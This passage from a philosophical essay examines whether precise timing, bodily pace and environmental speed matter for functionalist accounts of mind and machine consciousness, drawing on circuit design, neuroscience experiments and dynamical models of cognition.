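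| Delay on b's wire | Delay on a's wire | b comes on at the gate | a goes off at the gate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ns | 1 ns | 1 ns | 3 ns | Stays on |
| 1,000 ns | 1,000 ns | 1,000 ns | 1,002 ns | Stays on |
| 4 ns | 1 ns | 4 ns | 3 ns | Off for 1 ns |

Equal delays of any length cause no error, but a difference of three nanoseconds makes the signals arrive in the wrong order. If the output is connected to a counter, its flicker may add one to the count, and the circuit then continues from the wrong state. This is a race condition, in which the result depends on which signal arrives first.

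Race conditions don't refute the order-only view, because a circuit whose signals arrive in a different order makes different transitions, as do the scattered neurons in Zuboff's story. But they do limit what defenders of the view can say about timing. We can stretch any interval between steps in a machine with one clock without changing its transitions, but we usually can't stretch only one delay in a parallel network without changing them.

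### Circuits that wait for an answer

Engineers can avoid many races by making each part of a circuit wait for the others. The usual component for this is the C-element, which has two inputs and changes its output only after both have changed. If one signal arrives after a nanosecond and the other after a year, the output changes after a year, whichever signal comes first. The parts can also acknowledge signals, so that a sender waits for a reply before changing its signal again. A delay-insensitive circuit works correctly whatever the delays in its components and wires. If a mind could run on such a circuit, any part of the circuit could stop for a second or a century without changing the state transitions.

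Very few circuits are delay-insensitive, as Martin (1990) argued in *The Limitations to Delay-Insensitivity in Asynchronous Circuits*. Matherat and Jaekel explain that circuits built from simple components without internal loops are delay-insensitive only if every component is a C-element, which excludes most useful circuits. Manohar and Moses (2017), in *The Eventual C-Element Theorem for Delay-Insensitive Asynchronous Circuits*, found circuits that violated some of Martin's assumptions or results. They then proved a different version of his theorem, which also implies that the class of delay-insensitive circuits is very limited.

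Much of the trouble comes from forks, where a wire divides and carries one signal to two places. A part at the end of one branch may act on the signal, setting off changes elsewhere in the circuit, while the same signal is still travelling along the other branch. In *A Necessary and Sufficient Timing Assumption for Speed-Independent Circuits*, Keller, Katelman and Martin found that a large class of circuits avoids this problem if, and only if, the signal on one branch arrives before any rival signal that starts from the other branch and goes through a series of gates. The circuit works whether the direct wire and the rival path take one and five nanoseconds, one and five years, or one and two years.

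This requirement is about relative timing, but it is much weaker than requiring every ratio to stay the same, because one path only has to be faster than another by any amount. A mind that ran on such a circuit could tolerate large and irregular changes of pace, as long as the right signals still arrived first in a few cases.

Martin's theorem does not rule out a complicated mind that is delay-insensitive. Engineers can start from larger components, each with carefully timed wiring inside, and connect them so that delays between them don't cause errors. A brain might similarly need precise timing within small groups of neurons but not between distant regions, though whether it does is a question for neuroscience.

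When two parts of a circuit request the same resource, a component called an arbiter has to choose one. If the requests arrive almost together, there is no fixed limit on how long the arbiter may take to settle. A circuit whose parts all wait for one another can tolerate this delay. The Atari couldn't, because the television beam moves on whether or not the program is ready.

### The letter and the spirit

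Andres Campero and colleagues think a computational functionalist can require a mind to have the right timing, if timing can be part of a computation. Their 2025 survey, *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, sorts objections to machine consciousness by whether they concern a system's inputs and outputs, its algorithms or its physical make-up. It also grades them by strength. The weakest kind counts against computational functionalism but doesn't rule out conscious digital computers, while the strongest makes them impossible. The survey classes the claim that physical time matters as an objection of the weakest kind, about algorithms. Campero and colleagues think this claim conflicts with the letter of computational functionalism, since the usual definitions of an algorithm mention only the order of steps, but not with its spirit, since functionalists can adopt a richer idea of computation.

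They take the same view of parallel processing. Turing machines and finite-state automata don't directly describe several things happening at once, so a theory that requires true parallelism also departs from the usual definitions of computation. But computer scientists routinely study both timing and parallelism, and it would be odd to say that this work isn't about computation.

Philosophers usually say that computation is medium-independent, meaning that it doesn't matter what a computer is made of as long as its states follow the right rules. Ritchie and Klein admit that real-time tasks are not obviously medium-independent, because their deadlines depend on the hardware the computer is connected to. But they think these tasks can still be multiply realizable, like the task of lifting the valves in a car engine. Different devices could lift the valves, but any that worked would share some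 physical properties with a camshaft. Similarly, many kinds of chip could run Pac-Man on a television, but a computer made of water pipes would be far too slow.

How much of a concession this is depends on what "medium-independent" means. Williams, in *Two senses of medium independence*, distinguishes descriptions that are abstract because they are about abstract objects from those that are abstract because they leave details out. A timed automaton is an abstract mathematical object, like a Turing machine, and its description leaves out the material but includes the durations.

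Anil Seth would dispute that the spirit of functionalism survives. He sees computation as only a matter of sequence. Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* quotes him as saying that there could be "a microsecond or a million years between any state transition" without changing the computation. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) accepts that we could redefine computational functionalism to cover broader kinds of computation, but he thinks this would weaken the reason for believing it. The theory was attractive largely because it separated the mind from the material, and the broader kinds of computation are harder to separate from what performs them.

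Seth's argument is strongest against proposals such as Geoffrey Hinton's "mortal computation", in which a program can't be separated from the particular hardware that runs it. Requiring a computation to meet a deadline restricts the hardware much less. It rules out materials that are too slow or too unpredictable, but silicon chips are faster than neurons, and engineers build them to meet microsecond deadlines. Seth would have a better case if the timing that mattered in a brain depended on chemistry that nothing else could match.

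A functionalist could also stop calling the theory computational. Deadlines set by the outside world might fit better with the broadest of the five levels that Chandaria and colleagues distinguish, the organism together with its environment. The functionalist would then have little reason to care whether timing is part of computation. The question matters to Ritchie and Klein because dynamicists such as van Gelder and Port used timing to argue against computational theories of thought. Ritchie and Klein reply that if the brain is a computer with deadlines, the importance of timing is a reason to study real-time computation. This reply depends on the brain being a computer. The need to act on time doesn't show that it is one, since a governor also has to act on time and may not compute anything.

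Campero and colleagues use Ritchie and Klein's argument in a debate about consciousness, which raises a further problem. Ritchie and Klein show that timing can be part of a task that a system may perform well or badly, such as catching a ball or following a conversation. This gives a computational functionalist a good reason to include timing in an account of those abilities. But a toothache isn't an attempt to do anything by a certain time, and one that starts a second late still hurts. Anyone who thinks that experience itself needs a certain pace must therefore give a reason that doesn't depend on deadlines.

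## How much do brains depend on exact timing?

Brains use time differences of a few millionths of a second, yet some of their activity can run almost a third slower without losing its pattern. Critics of computational functionalism cite this precision, and a few think the brain's rhythms are part of what experience is. If those few are right, experience could need a certain pace even when nothing has to happen by a deadline.

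### Microseconds between the ears

A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. If we treat the head as a sphere of radius r, and the sound comes from far away at an angle θ from straight ahead, the difference is roughly

Δt = (r/c) × (θ + sin θ)

where c is the speed of sound and θ is in radians. For a head with a radius of 8.75 centimetres, in air where sound travels at 343 metres per second, this gives:

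| Direction of the sound | Difference between the ears |
|---|---|
| 1° to one side | 9 microseconds |
| 10° | 89 microseconds |
| 45° | 381 microseconds |
| 90° | 656 microseconds |

Under good conditions, people can tell when a sound in front of them moves by about 1°. Their brains must therefore register a difference of around nine microseconds between the sound's arrival times at the two ears, although a single nerve impulse lasts about a hundred times as long.

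The psychologist Lloyd Jeffress suggested in 1948 how a brain could use the difference in a sound's arrival time at the two ears to tell where it came from. Suppose a neuron fires only when impulses from both ears arrive together, and impulses from the left ear take 300 microseconds longer to reach it than those from the right. The neuron will then respond to sounds that reach the left ear 300 microseconds before the right. A row of such neurons with different delays would form a map of directions. Barn owls have a circuit much like this, but the one in mammals seems to work differently, and researchers still disagree about how.

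If we slowed a listener with Jeffress's circuit by a factor of a thousand, the extra delay in the fibre would grow to 300 milliseconds, but the sound would still reach the two ears 300 microseconds apart. The neuron with no extra delay would give the best match, and every sound would seem to come from straight ahead. Slowing the sound as well would solve the problem. The speed of sound therefore sets a real-time constraint on locating sounds by comparing arrival times, but not on hearing in general, since people who are deaf in one ear can still hear.

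### Synapses that respond to a gap

Timing also affects how neurons learn. In 1998 Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo grew neurons from the rat hippocampus in a dish and made pairs of connected neurons fire a controlled time apart, repeating this 60 times, once per second. The connection became stronger when the receiving neuron fired within 20 milliseconds after the sending neuron, and weaker when it fired within 20 milliseconds before.

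A simplified model of this has the effect fade exponentially as the gap grows. If the receiver fires s milliseconds after the sender, the connection changes by

Δw = A × e^(−s/τ)

where A is the largest possible change and τ sets how quickly the effect fades. If the receiver fires first, the change is negative. With A = 1 and τ = 20 milliseconds:

| When the receiver fires | Change in the connection |
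|---|---|
| 5 milliseconds after the sender | +0.78 |
| 60 milliseconds after the sender | +0.05 |
| 5 milliseconds before the sender | −0.78 |

The neurons fire in the same order in the top two rows, but the effect is about sixteen times as large in one as in the other. A description of only which neurons fire and in what order therefore leaves out something that determines what the brain will learn.

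A defender of the order-only view can reply that the description needs more states. The sender's impulse leaves chemical traces at the synapse that fade over tens of milliseconds, and a synapse with a fresh trace is in a different state from one with a faded trace. Once we include the traces, the gap makes a difference by changing which states follow which, as it did in the drinks machine with a clock. The model depends only on the ratio s/τ, so if the impulses and the chemistry slow down by the same factor, learning stays the same. If the impulses come ten times further apart but the chemistry doesn't slow down, the +0.78 in the top row falls to +0.08.

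Neurons in a dish may not follow quite the same rule as neurons in a brain. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, mentions that cultured neurons have unusual sets of receptors because they grow without some of the usual chemical signals. But few neuroscientists doubt that timing matters widely in the brain. Dean Buonomano, who studies how brains tell time, told The Transmitter (2025) that timing is "a universal property of neural circuits" and not a specialised function.

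### Cooling a songbird's brain

A male zebra finch sings a repeated phrase, or motif, that lasts between half a second and a second. Each syllable in it lasts about 100 milliseconds, and its duration varies by only about 1 per cent between performances. In *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, Long and Fee (2008) investigated which part of the brain sets this timing. Neurons work more slowly when they are cold, so cooling the part responsible should slow the song.

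They fitted a small electric cooler over a region called HVC on both sides of the brain. All ten birds sang more slowly, and at the coldest settings their motifs became between 16.9 and 44.9 per cent longer. The sounds themselves hardly changed. Every level of the song stretched by a similar amount:

| Part of the song | Average stretch per degree of cooling |
|---|---|
| Details within a syllable | 2.88% |
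| Start of one syllable to start of the next | 3.05% |
| Start of one motif to start of the next | 3.19% |
| Silent gaps between syllables | 3.70% |

Cooling didn't preserve relative timing perfectly, because the gaps stretched more than the syllables. At these average rates, 6.5 degrees of cooling would lengthen a 100-millisecond syllable to about 119 milliseconds and a 50-millisecond gap to about 62. The syllable would go from twice as long as the gap to about 1.9 times as long.

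HVC sends signals to another region, RA, which controls the neurons that work the vocal organ. When Long and Fee cooled RA by 10 degrees in anaesthetised birds, its neurons' spontaneous firing fell to about two-fifths of its normal rate. Yet cooling RA in singing birds had no detectable effect on the song's timing, once they allowed for the slight cooling of HVC that their probe also caused. So RA seems to follow HVC's timing rather than generate its own. Long and Fee suggest that neurons in HVC set one another off in a chain. Each HVC neuron that projects to RA fires one burst of about six milliseconds per motif, and cooling HVC could add a small delay at every step.

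The finch's muscles, the air in its throat and most of its brain kept their normal pace, so this isn't a case of uniform rescaling. The song survived because the rest of the system waited for the slow part, as in a circuit designed to tolerate delays. Even cooling HVC on only one side left the sounds normal, although it stretched the song less evenly. If the two sides had worked independently after the start of each motif, they would have been more than a syllable apart by the end, so something must bring them back into step during the song.

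The small circuit of neurons that controls a crab's stomach muscles comes closer to uniform rescaling. It makes the muscles contract in a repeating three-part rhythm. In 2010 Lamont Tang, Eve Marder and colleagues found that warming the circuit from 7 to 23°C made this rhythm about four times as fast, but each group of neurons in the circuit still fired at almost the same point in the cycle.

### The same pattern at another speed

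Brains can also change speed without a change in temperature. *Temporal scaling and computing time in neural circuits*, a review of research on how brains tell time, describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues. They trained two monkeys to wait either 800 or 1,500 milliseconds after a flash before moving their eyes or pressing a button. The colour of a spot on the screen indicated how long to wait.

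The activity of many neurons in the medial frontal cortex rose and fell several times during the wait. This pattern stretched or shrank to fit the length of the wait, both between the two intervals and when a monkey was slightly early or late on a trial. A drug that silenced the region made the monkeys' timing worse, so the activity there helped them time the wait.

Some of the neural activity did not stretch. Wang and colleagues separated the population's activity into components and scored how well each matched itself at different speeds (1 is a perfect match). For hand movements, one monkey's two largest components scored 0.91 and 0.97, but the third scored only 0.20. In a model network that learned the task, a steady external input could set the speed by changing how strongly the neurons responded to one another.

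Rats seem to use a similar method. *Stable sequential dynamics in prefrontal cortex represents subjective estimation of time* reports that neurons in the prefrontal cortex fired one after another while rats timed an interval. The speed of the sequence closely tracked the interval on each trial, and most of the rats' errors came from sequences that ended too soon.

These brains did the same kind of thing at different speeds, which somewhat supports the view that relative timing matters more than clock time. But the changes in speed were modest. The monkeys' longer interval was less than twice the shorter one, and no one has slowed a brain a thousandfold.

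We can also learn very little about experience from the experiments. If we changed the timing in someone's brain but left all later states the same, the person would describe their experience exactly as before, whether or not it had changed. If some later state did change, and the person reported feeling different, we couldn't tell whether the timing had affected the experience directly or only through that state.

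### Are brain rhythms part of feeling?

Large groups of neurons often fire in rhythm. Godfrey-Smith (2026) considers whether these rhythms are an unimportant by-product of other activity, help keep the brain's activity under control without contributing to thought or feeling, or are part of thinking and feeling. He admits that it is hard to show that they do more than support other processes, but in *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation* he argues that consciousness comes from electrical oscillations in living brains, and that artificial hardware is unlikely to reproduce them.

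Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed in 1990 that consciousness is connected with neurons firing in step at around 40 cycles a second. If we slowed a brain uniformly by a factor of a thousand, its neurons would still fire in step, but only once every 25 seconds. Someone who thinks firing in step is what matters can accept that the slow brain is conscious, but someone who thinks the frequency itself matters can't, and has to explain what is special about 40 cycles a second. Firing in step can't be sufficient for consciousness, since large numbers of neurons also do so during seizures in which people lose consciousness.

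A functionalist can accommodate each of Godfrey-Smith's possibilities. If the rhythms are just a by-product of brain activity, a functional description can leave them out. If they affect what the neurons do next, the description should include them, and other hardware could in principle produce rhythms with the same effects. Functionalism would have to be false only if the rhythms contribute to experience without affecting anything the brain does.

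More generally, Godfrey-Smith (2023) also doubts that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate of a brain in different hardware makes sense, because functional similarity comes in degrees. Timing is his simplest example. Some facts about timing clearly matter to what a brain does, such as how long a process takes overall and which processes happen at once. Others probably don't matter much, but a machine that didn't share them would still differ from a brain in what its parts do.

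This is a problem for Chalmers's principle that two systems with the same fine-grained organisation have the same experiences, because machines may never have exactly the same organisation as a brain. Functionalists could say that the more similar two systems are, the more similar their minds will be. That works well for memory or skill, but it is harder to apply to whether a system has any experience at all, which many people think can't be a matter of degree.

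### Can a living brain stand still?

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth gives a different reason for concluding that brain activity is anchored in continuous time in a way that algorithms are not. A living thing has to work constantly to stop itself falling apart, whereas an algorithm specifies only a sequence of steps. A computer also needs energy, if only to keep its 1s and 0s from changing, but the algorithm it runs does not.

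A warm brain can't stop for a century between two steps, because its cells begin to die within minutes of losing their blood supply. But computer memory that needs constant refreshing also loses its data in a long pause, and no one concludes from this that the program requires a certain speed. Seth's argument works only if the work of staying alive is part of the mind, and not just something that keeps the brain in existence.

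To repair the aorta, surgeons sometimes cool a patient to around 18°C and stop the circulation, often for up to half an hour. The brain's electrical activity can fall silent, yet most patients wake with their memories and personality intact. The pause is incomplete because some chemistry continues in the cold, and patients don't wake in the middle of the thought they were having when the anaesthetic took effect. Still, these cases show that a human mind can survive a long interruption in the activity that most theories connect with thinking.

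Seth's best evidence that staying alive is part of the mind comes from work by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who found that some neurons seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful waste. If so, we can't separate a neuron's signals from its metabolism, and Seth thinks a silicon replacement would need a silicon metabolism. That seems too strong. Other neurons respond to the impulse whatever its cause, so a chip could calculate how much waste a real neuron would have produced and fire at the same moments. The chip would have to do more than a simple neuron model does, but it wouldn't have to produce waste.

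Seth adds that experience flows rather than jumping from one state to the next. But a film also seems to flow, though it is made of separate pictures, and Herzog's experiments with offset lines suggest that visual experience may change in jumps.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth lists precise timing among the brain's possible "non-computational" functions, along with electric fields and freely spreading chemicals. A functionalist who isn't committed to computation can accept all of these. Seth argues that the difficulty of replacing neurons makes silicon minds less plausible, but grants that it doesn't prove them impossible.

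### How hard is it to replace a neuron?

Cao examines these difficulties in the story of gradual replacement, where a chip has to respond to its neighbours exactly as a neuron would. But neurons do much more than send impulses. Some release nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes and affects nearby cells, so a chip would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. A neuron's activity also changes how it responds later. Cao says speed matters too, because many mental states can perform their functions only if they respond quickly enough and in time with other processes or the environment.

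Cao doubts that anything very different from a brain could have the same organisation. Her view is compatible with Chalmers's principle, and she isn't making a claim about consciousness.

A functionalist might reply that a computer could simulate all this chemistry. Cao answers that simulating the interaction of even two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a huge amount of computing. Simulations of this kind typically advance about two femtoseconds at a time, so one millisecond takes 5 × 10¹¹ steps. At 5,000 steps a second, that would take more than three years. The blog post *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"* similarly argues that an artificial neuron would have to match a real one's running time as well as its inputs and outputs.

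How demanding a simulation is to run matters most when it has to keep up with something, as a chip in a living brain or a simulated brain controlling a robot would. *Is the mind a program?*, which criticises computational functionalism, separates a practical version of the theory from a theoretical one. Under the practical version, a simulation on a computer that fits on Earth would have the brain's experiences if it ran at the brain's speed. A simulation that took three years over each millisecond would fail this condition, but on the order-only view it could still be a mind if its surroundings were equally slow. To rule this out, Cao would need an argument that slowness matters even then, and her remarks about keeping in time with the environment don't provide one.

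A replacement also may not need to copy a neuron molecule by molecule. A one-gigahertz chip has a million clock cycles per millisecond, which is plenty of time to calculate when a neuron would fire, if a simpler model predicts this well enough. A brain has to work despite small random variations in when its neurons fire. A chip whose errors were smaller than those variations would disturb the brain no more than its own neurons do. Cao herself is agnostic, or even optimistic, about machines that match particular abilities under restricted conditions. Her doubts are mainly about reproducing everything a whole brain does.

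### Computation that can't leave its material

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru want to keep the idea that brains compute but change what computation means. In a talk on their work, Milinkovic and Aru, in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, Milinkovic says that in living things "computational time is physical time", whereas digital machines only approximate it. He and Aru think a conscious system may need three features:

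- It combines separate events, such as nerve impulses, with continuous ones, such as changing electric fields.
- Its small-scale and large-scale activity depend on each other, so that no single level of description is complete.
- Its structure and its activity shape each other, partly because energy is scarce.

One of Milinkovic's examples is dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals. They respond to the order and timing of their inputs. But as with the synapse, their present state is enough to account for what they do next if it includes the electrical and chemical traces that earlier signals left behind. Earlier steps make a further difference only if we define a step as the latest signals alone.

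Milinkovic also reports measurements of how closely the brain's small-scale and large-scale activity depend on each other. The two are more closely connected in people who are awake than in people under the anaesthetics propofol or xenon. Ketamine, under which people often have vivid experiences, sometimes preserves or increases the connection. These results fit the theory, but the connection is also weaker in REM sleep, when people have many of their most vivid dreams, so its strength can't be a simple measure of whether someone is conscious. Milinkovic says that the three features are at best necessary for consciousness, not sufficient.

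The neurologist Steven Novella agrees that the brain mixes discrete and continuous events and that its hardware is hard to separate from its software. But he suggests in *Biological vs Artificial Consciousness* (2025) that the brain's energy limits may be incidental to consciousness, and he thinks a completely simulated brain would probably be conscious.

In 2022, Marcus Arvan and Corey Maley gave another argument against consciousness in digital machines. A louder sound makes some neurons fire faster and also seems louder, so the firing rate and the experience both rise with the stimulus. Binary digits don't rise with the number they represent, since going from 7 to 8 changes 0111 to 1000, which has fewer 1s. Arvan and Maley argue that if panpsychism is true, and the smallest physical things already have some form of experience, then a brain may use graded quantities like firing rates to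 combine these into a single experience, which a digital computer can't do.

Most functionalists will reject the panpsychism, and without it the argument is much weaker. The example of loudness still raises a question about timing, because a firing rate is a number of impulses per second. Suppose a neuron fires 100 times a second, and the neurons that receive its signals add up the five impulses that arrive in each 50 milliseconds. If the whole brain runs ten times slower, the neuron fires ten times a second, but the receiving neurons now add up impulses over 500 milliseconds and still get five. A person with the slowed brain should hear a quieter sound if loudness depends on impulses per second, but an equally loud one if it depends on the number the receiving neurons add up. The person would describe the sound the same way in either case, and we can't tell which answer is right from anything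 about graded quantities.

### What energy has to do with speed

The philosopher Paul Thagard argues against functionalism on the grounds that processing information takes energy, and the amount depends on the material. Animals that recognised predators too slowly would die out, but thinking faster takes more energy. Thagard therefore thinks that minds depend on what they are made of, though he accepts that his argument isn't strictly deductive and that there may be exceptions.

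He cites an estimate that an artificial neural network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on conventional computers, about as much as a nuclear power plant produces. The brain uses about 20 watts. This difference is a strong reason to think that evolution wouldn't have produced minds that work like conventional computers, but a weaker reason to think that such minds are impossible, since people could supply that much power.

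On the order-only view, such a mind could also run on less power. If each step takes a fixed amount of energy and idle hardware uses none, running the network 25 million times more slowly would reduce its power to 20 watts. A second of thought would then take about nine and a half months. This mind would be too slow to escape a predator. Thagard's argument shows that energy constrains which minds can survive in a world like ours, but it gives no reason to deny that this one would be thinking.

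### How much detail matters?

Functionalists can add to their description of a brain's organisation any timing that affects what the brain does next. The more they add, the fewer things will fit the description. Cao acknowledges that a very fine-grained functionalism pushes us towards biological chauvinism, and she largely accepts this. She thinks functionalism doesn't have to include multiple realizability, since functionalists could agree with identity theorists about which creatures have minds but give different reasons.

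Weiskopf's warning about "mathematical biography" applies here too. If the description included every duration, even a single finch couldn't return to an earlier mental state after its brain cooled by a few degrees.

Whether a machine could match the timing that matters is partly an engineering question. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel distinguishes critics who think computers will never do what conscious animals do from those who think a computer that did all of it would still lack experience. In reply to the first group, he points out that ordinary computers are already fast enough to approximate continuous and parallel processes well. Computers can't yet match a frog at acting in a complicated world in real time, but he sees no argument in principle that they never will.

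The claim that such a computer would still lack experience is harder to test. Schwitzgebel doesn't rule it out, but he thinks its defenders must explain why consciousness would depend on something that makes no difference to learning, speech, planning or any other broad ability. He also argues that intelligent life elsewhere has probably evolved in many materials, and that it would be a strange coincidence if only creatures like us were conscious. Aliens with different chemistry would probably also have different rhythms and reaction times, so the same argument counts against tying consciousness to the human brain's frequencies.

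## Does a mind need a body and a world that set its pace?

A brain normally has a body to move and surroundings that change at their own pace. Whether this matters to functionalists depends on where they place a mind's inputs and outputs. When someone catches a ball, the input could be the flying ball or the impulses in the optic nerve, and the output could be the catch or the impulses to the arm. If only the impulses count, a brain that ran ten times slower could still have the same functional organisation. If the ball and the catch count, slowing the brain changes its organisation, because a flying ball no longer leads to a catch.

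### Where do inputs and outputs end?

Block argues that functionalists can't specify a mind's inputs and outputs without finding minds in too many things or too few. Those who rely on common sense usually mention light reaching the eyes and movements of the arms and legs. But snakes have neither arms nor legs, and we can imagine intelligent creatures that handle objects with magnetic fields. Psychofunctionalists can mention nerve impulses instead, but then nothing without nerves has a mind. A separate list of inputs and outputs for each species wouldn't tell us what all creatures in pain have in common, which is the same objection functionalists raise when identity theorists offer a list of brain states.

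Functionalists could instead require only that a system have inputs and outputs of some kind, related to its states in the right way. Block replies by imagining a rich sheikh who gains control of Bolivia's economy and gives it the same functional organisation as his own mind. The inputs and outputs are money flowing in and out, and the states can be any economic quantities he likes, such as the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments. Block thinks it is as certain as anything about minds that this economy would not have one.

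Unlike Putnam's rock, this economy could meet the counterfactual condition, since the sheikh has to set up financial arrangements that would respond in the right way. A rule that minds must keep pace with the world wouldn't exclude it either. An economy that changed state once a day would be far too slow to catch a ball, but its inputs are payments, so it doesn't need to catch one. The rule can't exclude any system until we specify which parts of the world that system has to deal with.

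Block also imagines someone so badly burned that their best way to communicate is to alter the electrical activity of their brain. An exciting thought produces a pattern that other people read as a dot in Morse code, and a dull thought produces a dash. People might reply by stimulating the brain to cause long and short afterimages. The patient's brain is now part of their input and output devices. Functionalists say that no single physical description fits everything that could realise a given mental state. If they are right, no single physical description fits every possible input and output either, because inputs and outputs can include mental states such as these thoughts and afterimages.

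Block offers this as a challenge to functionalists, not a proof that they are wrong. They could reply that the boundary of a mind can move without being arbitrary. The patient's electrodes carry messages, whereas the balance of payments gives the sheikh's economy no information about its surroundings. But they would then have to explain what a message is without using mental terms, or their definition of the mind would be circular.

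### Catching a ball at a tenth of the speed

Suppose, for illustration, that a thrown ball is in the air for 0.5 seconds and that an agent needs 0.2 seconds after the throw to get its hand into place.

| What we slow down tenfold | Hand in place after | Ball arrives after | Delay divided by flight time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 0.4 | Catch |
| Only the agent | 2 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 4 | Miss |
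| The agent and the ball | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.4 | Catch |

If the agent runs *a* times slower and the ball *w* times slower, the hand is in place on time whenever

0.2a < 0.5w, which means a/w < 2.5

So the agent can be as slow as we like, provided it doesn't slow down more than 2.5 times as much as the ball. Action depends on the ratio between the agent's speed and its world's.

Slowing the ball means making it follow the same path in ten times the time, which would require gravity to be a hundred times weaker. Throwing it higher would not slow it down. A ball thrown straight up that returns after half a second rises about 31 centimetres. To stay up for five seconds, it would have to rise about 31 metres, and it would return at ten times the speed. The slow agent would have its hand in place but would probably not close its fingers in time.

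The slow agent also sees less of the ball. If it normally takes in a new picture every 0.05 seconds, it gets ten pictures of a ball that is in flight for half a second. At a tenth of the speed, it gets one. It would still respond to any given series of pictures as it did before, just as a drinks machine follows the same state table whether a customer puts in ten coins or one. So neither seeing less of the ball nor missing it shows that the agent has a different mind.

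### Babies who reach for the wrong place

Delays can also affect what a baby seems to know. The psychologist Jean Piaget repeatedly hid a toy at one place, A, and let a baby find it each time. He then hid it at a second place, B, while the baby watched. Babies between about seven and twelve months old often reach for A again. Piaget thought they did not yet understand that an object exists independently of what they do.

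Esther Thelen, Gregor Schöner, Christian Scheier and Linda Smith question this explanation in *The dynamics of embodiment* (2001). Babies usually reach for B if they can reach at once, and make the error only after a delay. In 1985 Adele Diamond found that the delay needed to produce the error grew from under 2 seconds at seven and a half months to over 10 seconds at twelve months. Young babies also searched as well as twelve-month-olds when experimenters sat them down for the A trials and stood them up for the B trials. Babies even make the error when there is no toy and the experimenter only draws attention to a lid, so the error can't depend entirely on what they believe about hidden objects.

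Thelen and her co-authors modelled the baby's decision as activity on a map of the places it could reach for. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, gives the equation, which we can write for each place on the map as

τ × du/dt = −u + S(task) + S(cue) + S(memory) + g

Here u is the activity at that place, and τ sets how quickly it changes. The three inputs come from the layout of the task, the sight of the toy being hidden, and the memory of earlier reaches. The last term, g, represents the effects of other places on the map, which change as the baby gets older. When the activity at some place passes a threshold, the baby reaches for that place.

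We can illustrate this roughly with only the cue and the memory. Suppose the cue gives B a strength of 1 that fades as e^(−t/2), with t in seconds, while the habit of reaching for A has a steady strength of 0.3. If the baby stands up, the habit's strength falls to 0.1, because the baby formed it while sitting.

| Baby | Delay | Strength of A | Strength of B | Reaches for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting | None | 0.3 | 1.00 | B |
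| Sitting | 3 seconds | 0.3 | 0.22 | A |
| Standing for the B trial | 3 seconds | 0.1 | 0.22 | B |
| Sitting, ten times slower | 3 seconds | 0.3 | 0.86 | B |
| Sitting, ten times slower | 30 seconds | 0.3 | 0.22 | A |

A baby slowed tenfold would pass the usual test, if it could follow the hiding at all, because its memory of the cue would hardly have faded. This would not show that it understood objects better. The error depends on how long the experimenter waits compared with how long the baby remembers the cue.

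The effect of posture suggests that babies remember where to reach partly in terms of what their bodies were doing, but it does not show that the memory is outside the head. The map in the model could be in the brain, and Zednik notes that Thelen and her co-authors meant to consider which brain areas might contain it. Standing up presumably affects the map through signals from the muscles and the organs of balance, and the same signals might have the same effect if the baby stayed in its chair.

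### Telling circles from diamonds by moving

A simulated agent that Randall Beer analysed in 2003 is better evidence that a cognitive process can extend beyond the brain. The agent moves left and right along the floor of a two-dimensional world while a circle or a diamond falls towards it. It has 14 artificial neurons: seven receive signals from distance sensors, five connect to one another, and two control its movement. Beer set the strengths of the connections by artificial evolution, in which a program repeatedly makes random changes and keeps the versions that work best, until the agent caught circles and avoided diamonds.

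The agent moves from side to side under the falling object before it settles beneath it or moves away. To explain this, Beer worked out which way the agent would eventually move if the object stayed still at each possible position. It would move towards the object from some positions and away from it from others. In an actual run the object keeps moving, so the neurons are always adjusting. If the agent crosses a region quickly, it leaves before the neurons have adjusted and continues in the same direction, but if it stays longer, it turns round. Circles and diamonds lead to different sequences of turns.

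Zednik points out that if the agent moved sideways faster, it would overshoot more often, which would change what it caught and avoided. The speed of the body relative to the neurons is therefore part of how the agent tells the shapes apart.

The speed of the world matters too. In Beer's equations, the object falls 3 units of distance per unit of time, and the agent can move at most 5. If the world is 275 units high, as in Fitzpatrick's reconstruction in *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, the fall takes about 92 units of time, and the agent could travel up to 458 units before it ends. If we slowed only the agent tenfold, it could travel at most 46 units, barely the width of one of Fitzpatrick's diamonds, and would have no time to scan. If we slowed the object tenfold as well, the agent would do exactly what it did before.

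Zednik concludes that the mechanism includes the brain, the body and the environment, because the agent can scan only if its movements change what it senses. He relies on the philosopher Carl Craver's rule that a mechanism includes everything relevant to the phenomenon being explained. Beer wrote that the network, taken alone, does not "know" the difference between circles and diamonds. De Pinedo and Noble hold in *Mind/body problems?* that knowledge and meaning in general belong to an agent and its world together. They still think we need to describe the agent as a circle-catcher, because hardly anyone could work out what it was doing from the equations alone.

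But Zednik's conclusion depends on what we want to explain. Although scanning needs something that moves and something to scan, suppose we want to explain only how the network gets from its signals to a choice. We could record the sensor signals during one run and feed them to the same network without a body. In Fitzpatrick's version nothing varies at random, so the network would go through exactly the same states. If we altered a neuron partway through both runs, however, they could differ, because the recorded signals would not change in response. A functionalist who puts the inputs at the sensors can say that the network's thinking was complete both times, while one who includes the world will say that half the process was missing the second time. We can't tell from Beer's agent which of them is right.

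Fitzpatrick's own agents also relied on width, a simpler cue than Beer had expected. The diamonds were 42.4 units across and the circles 30, and when he made a circle 42.4 units wide, the agent avoided it. Swapping one shape for the other changed the agent's response only if he did it early enough in the object's fall. During a short critical period, a small push to either of two neurons could make the agent treat a diamond as a circle. So parts of the process happen inside the network at definite times, even if the agent has to move to get the information.

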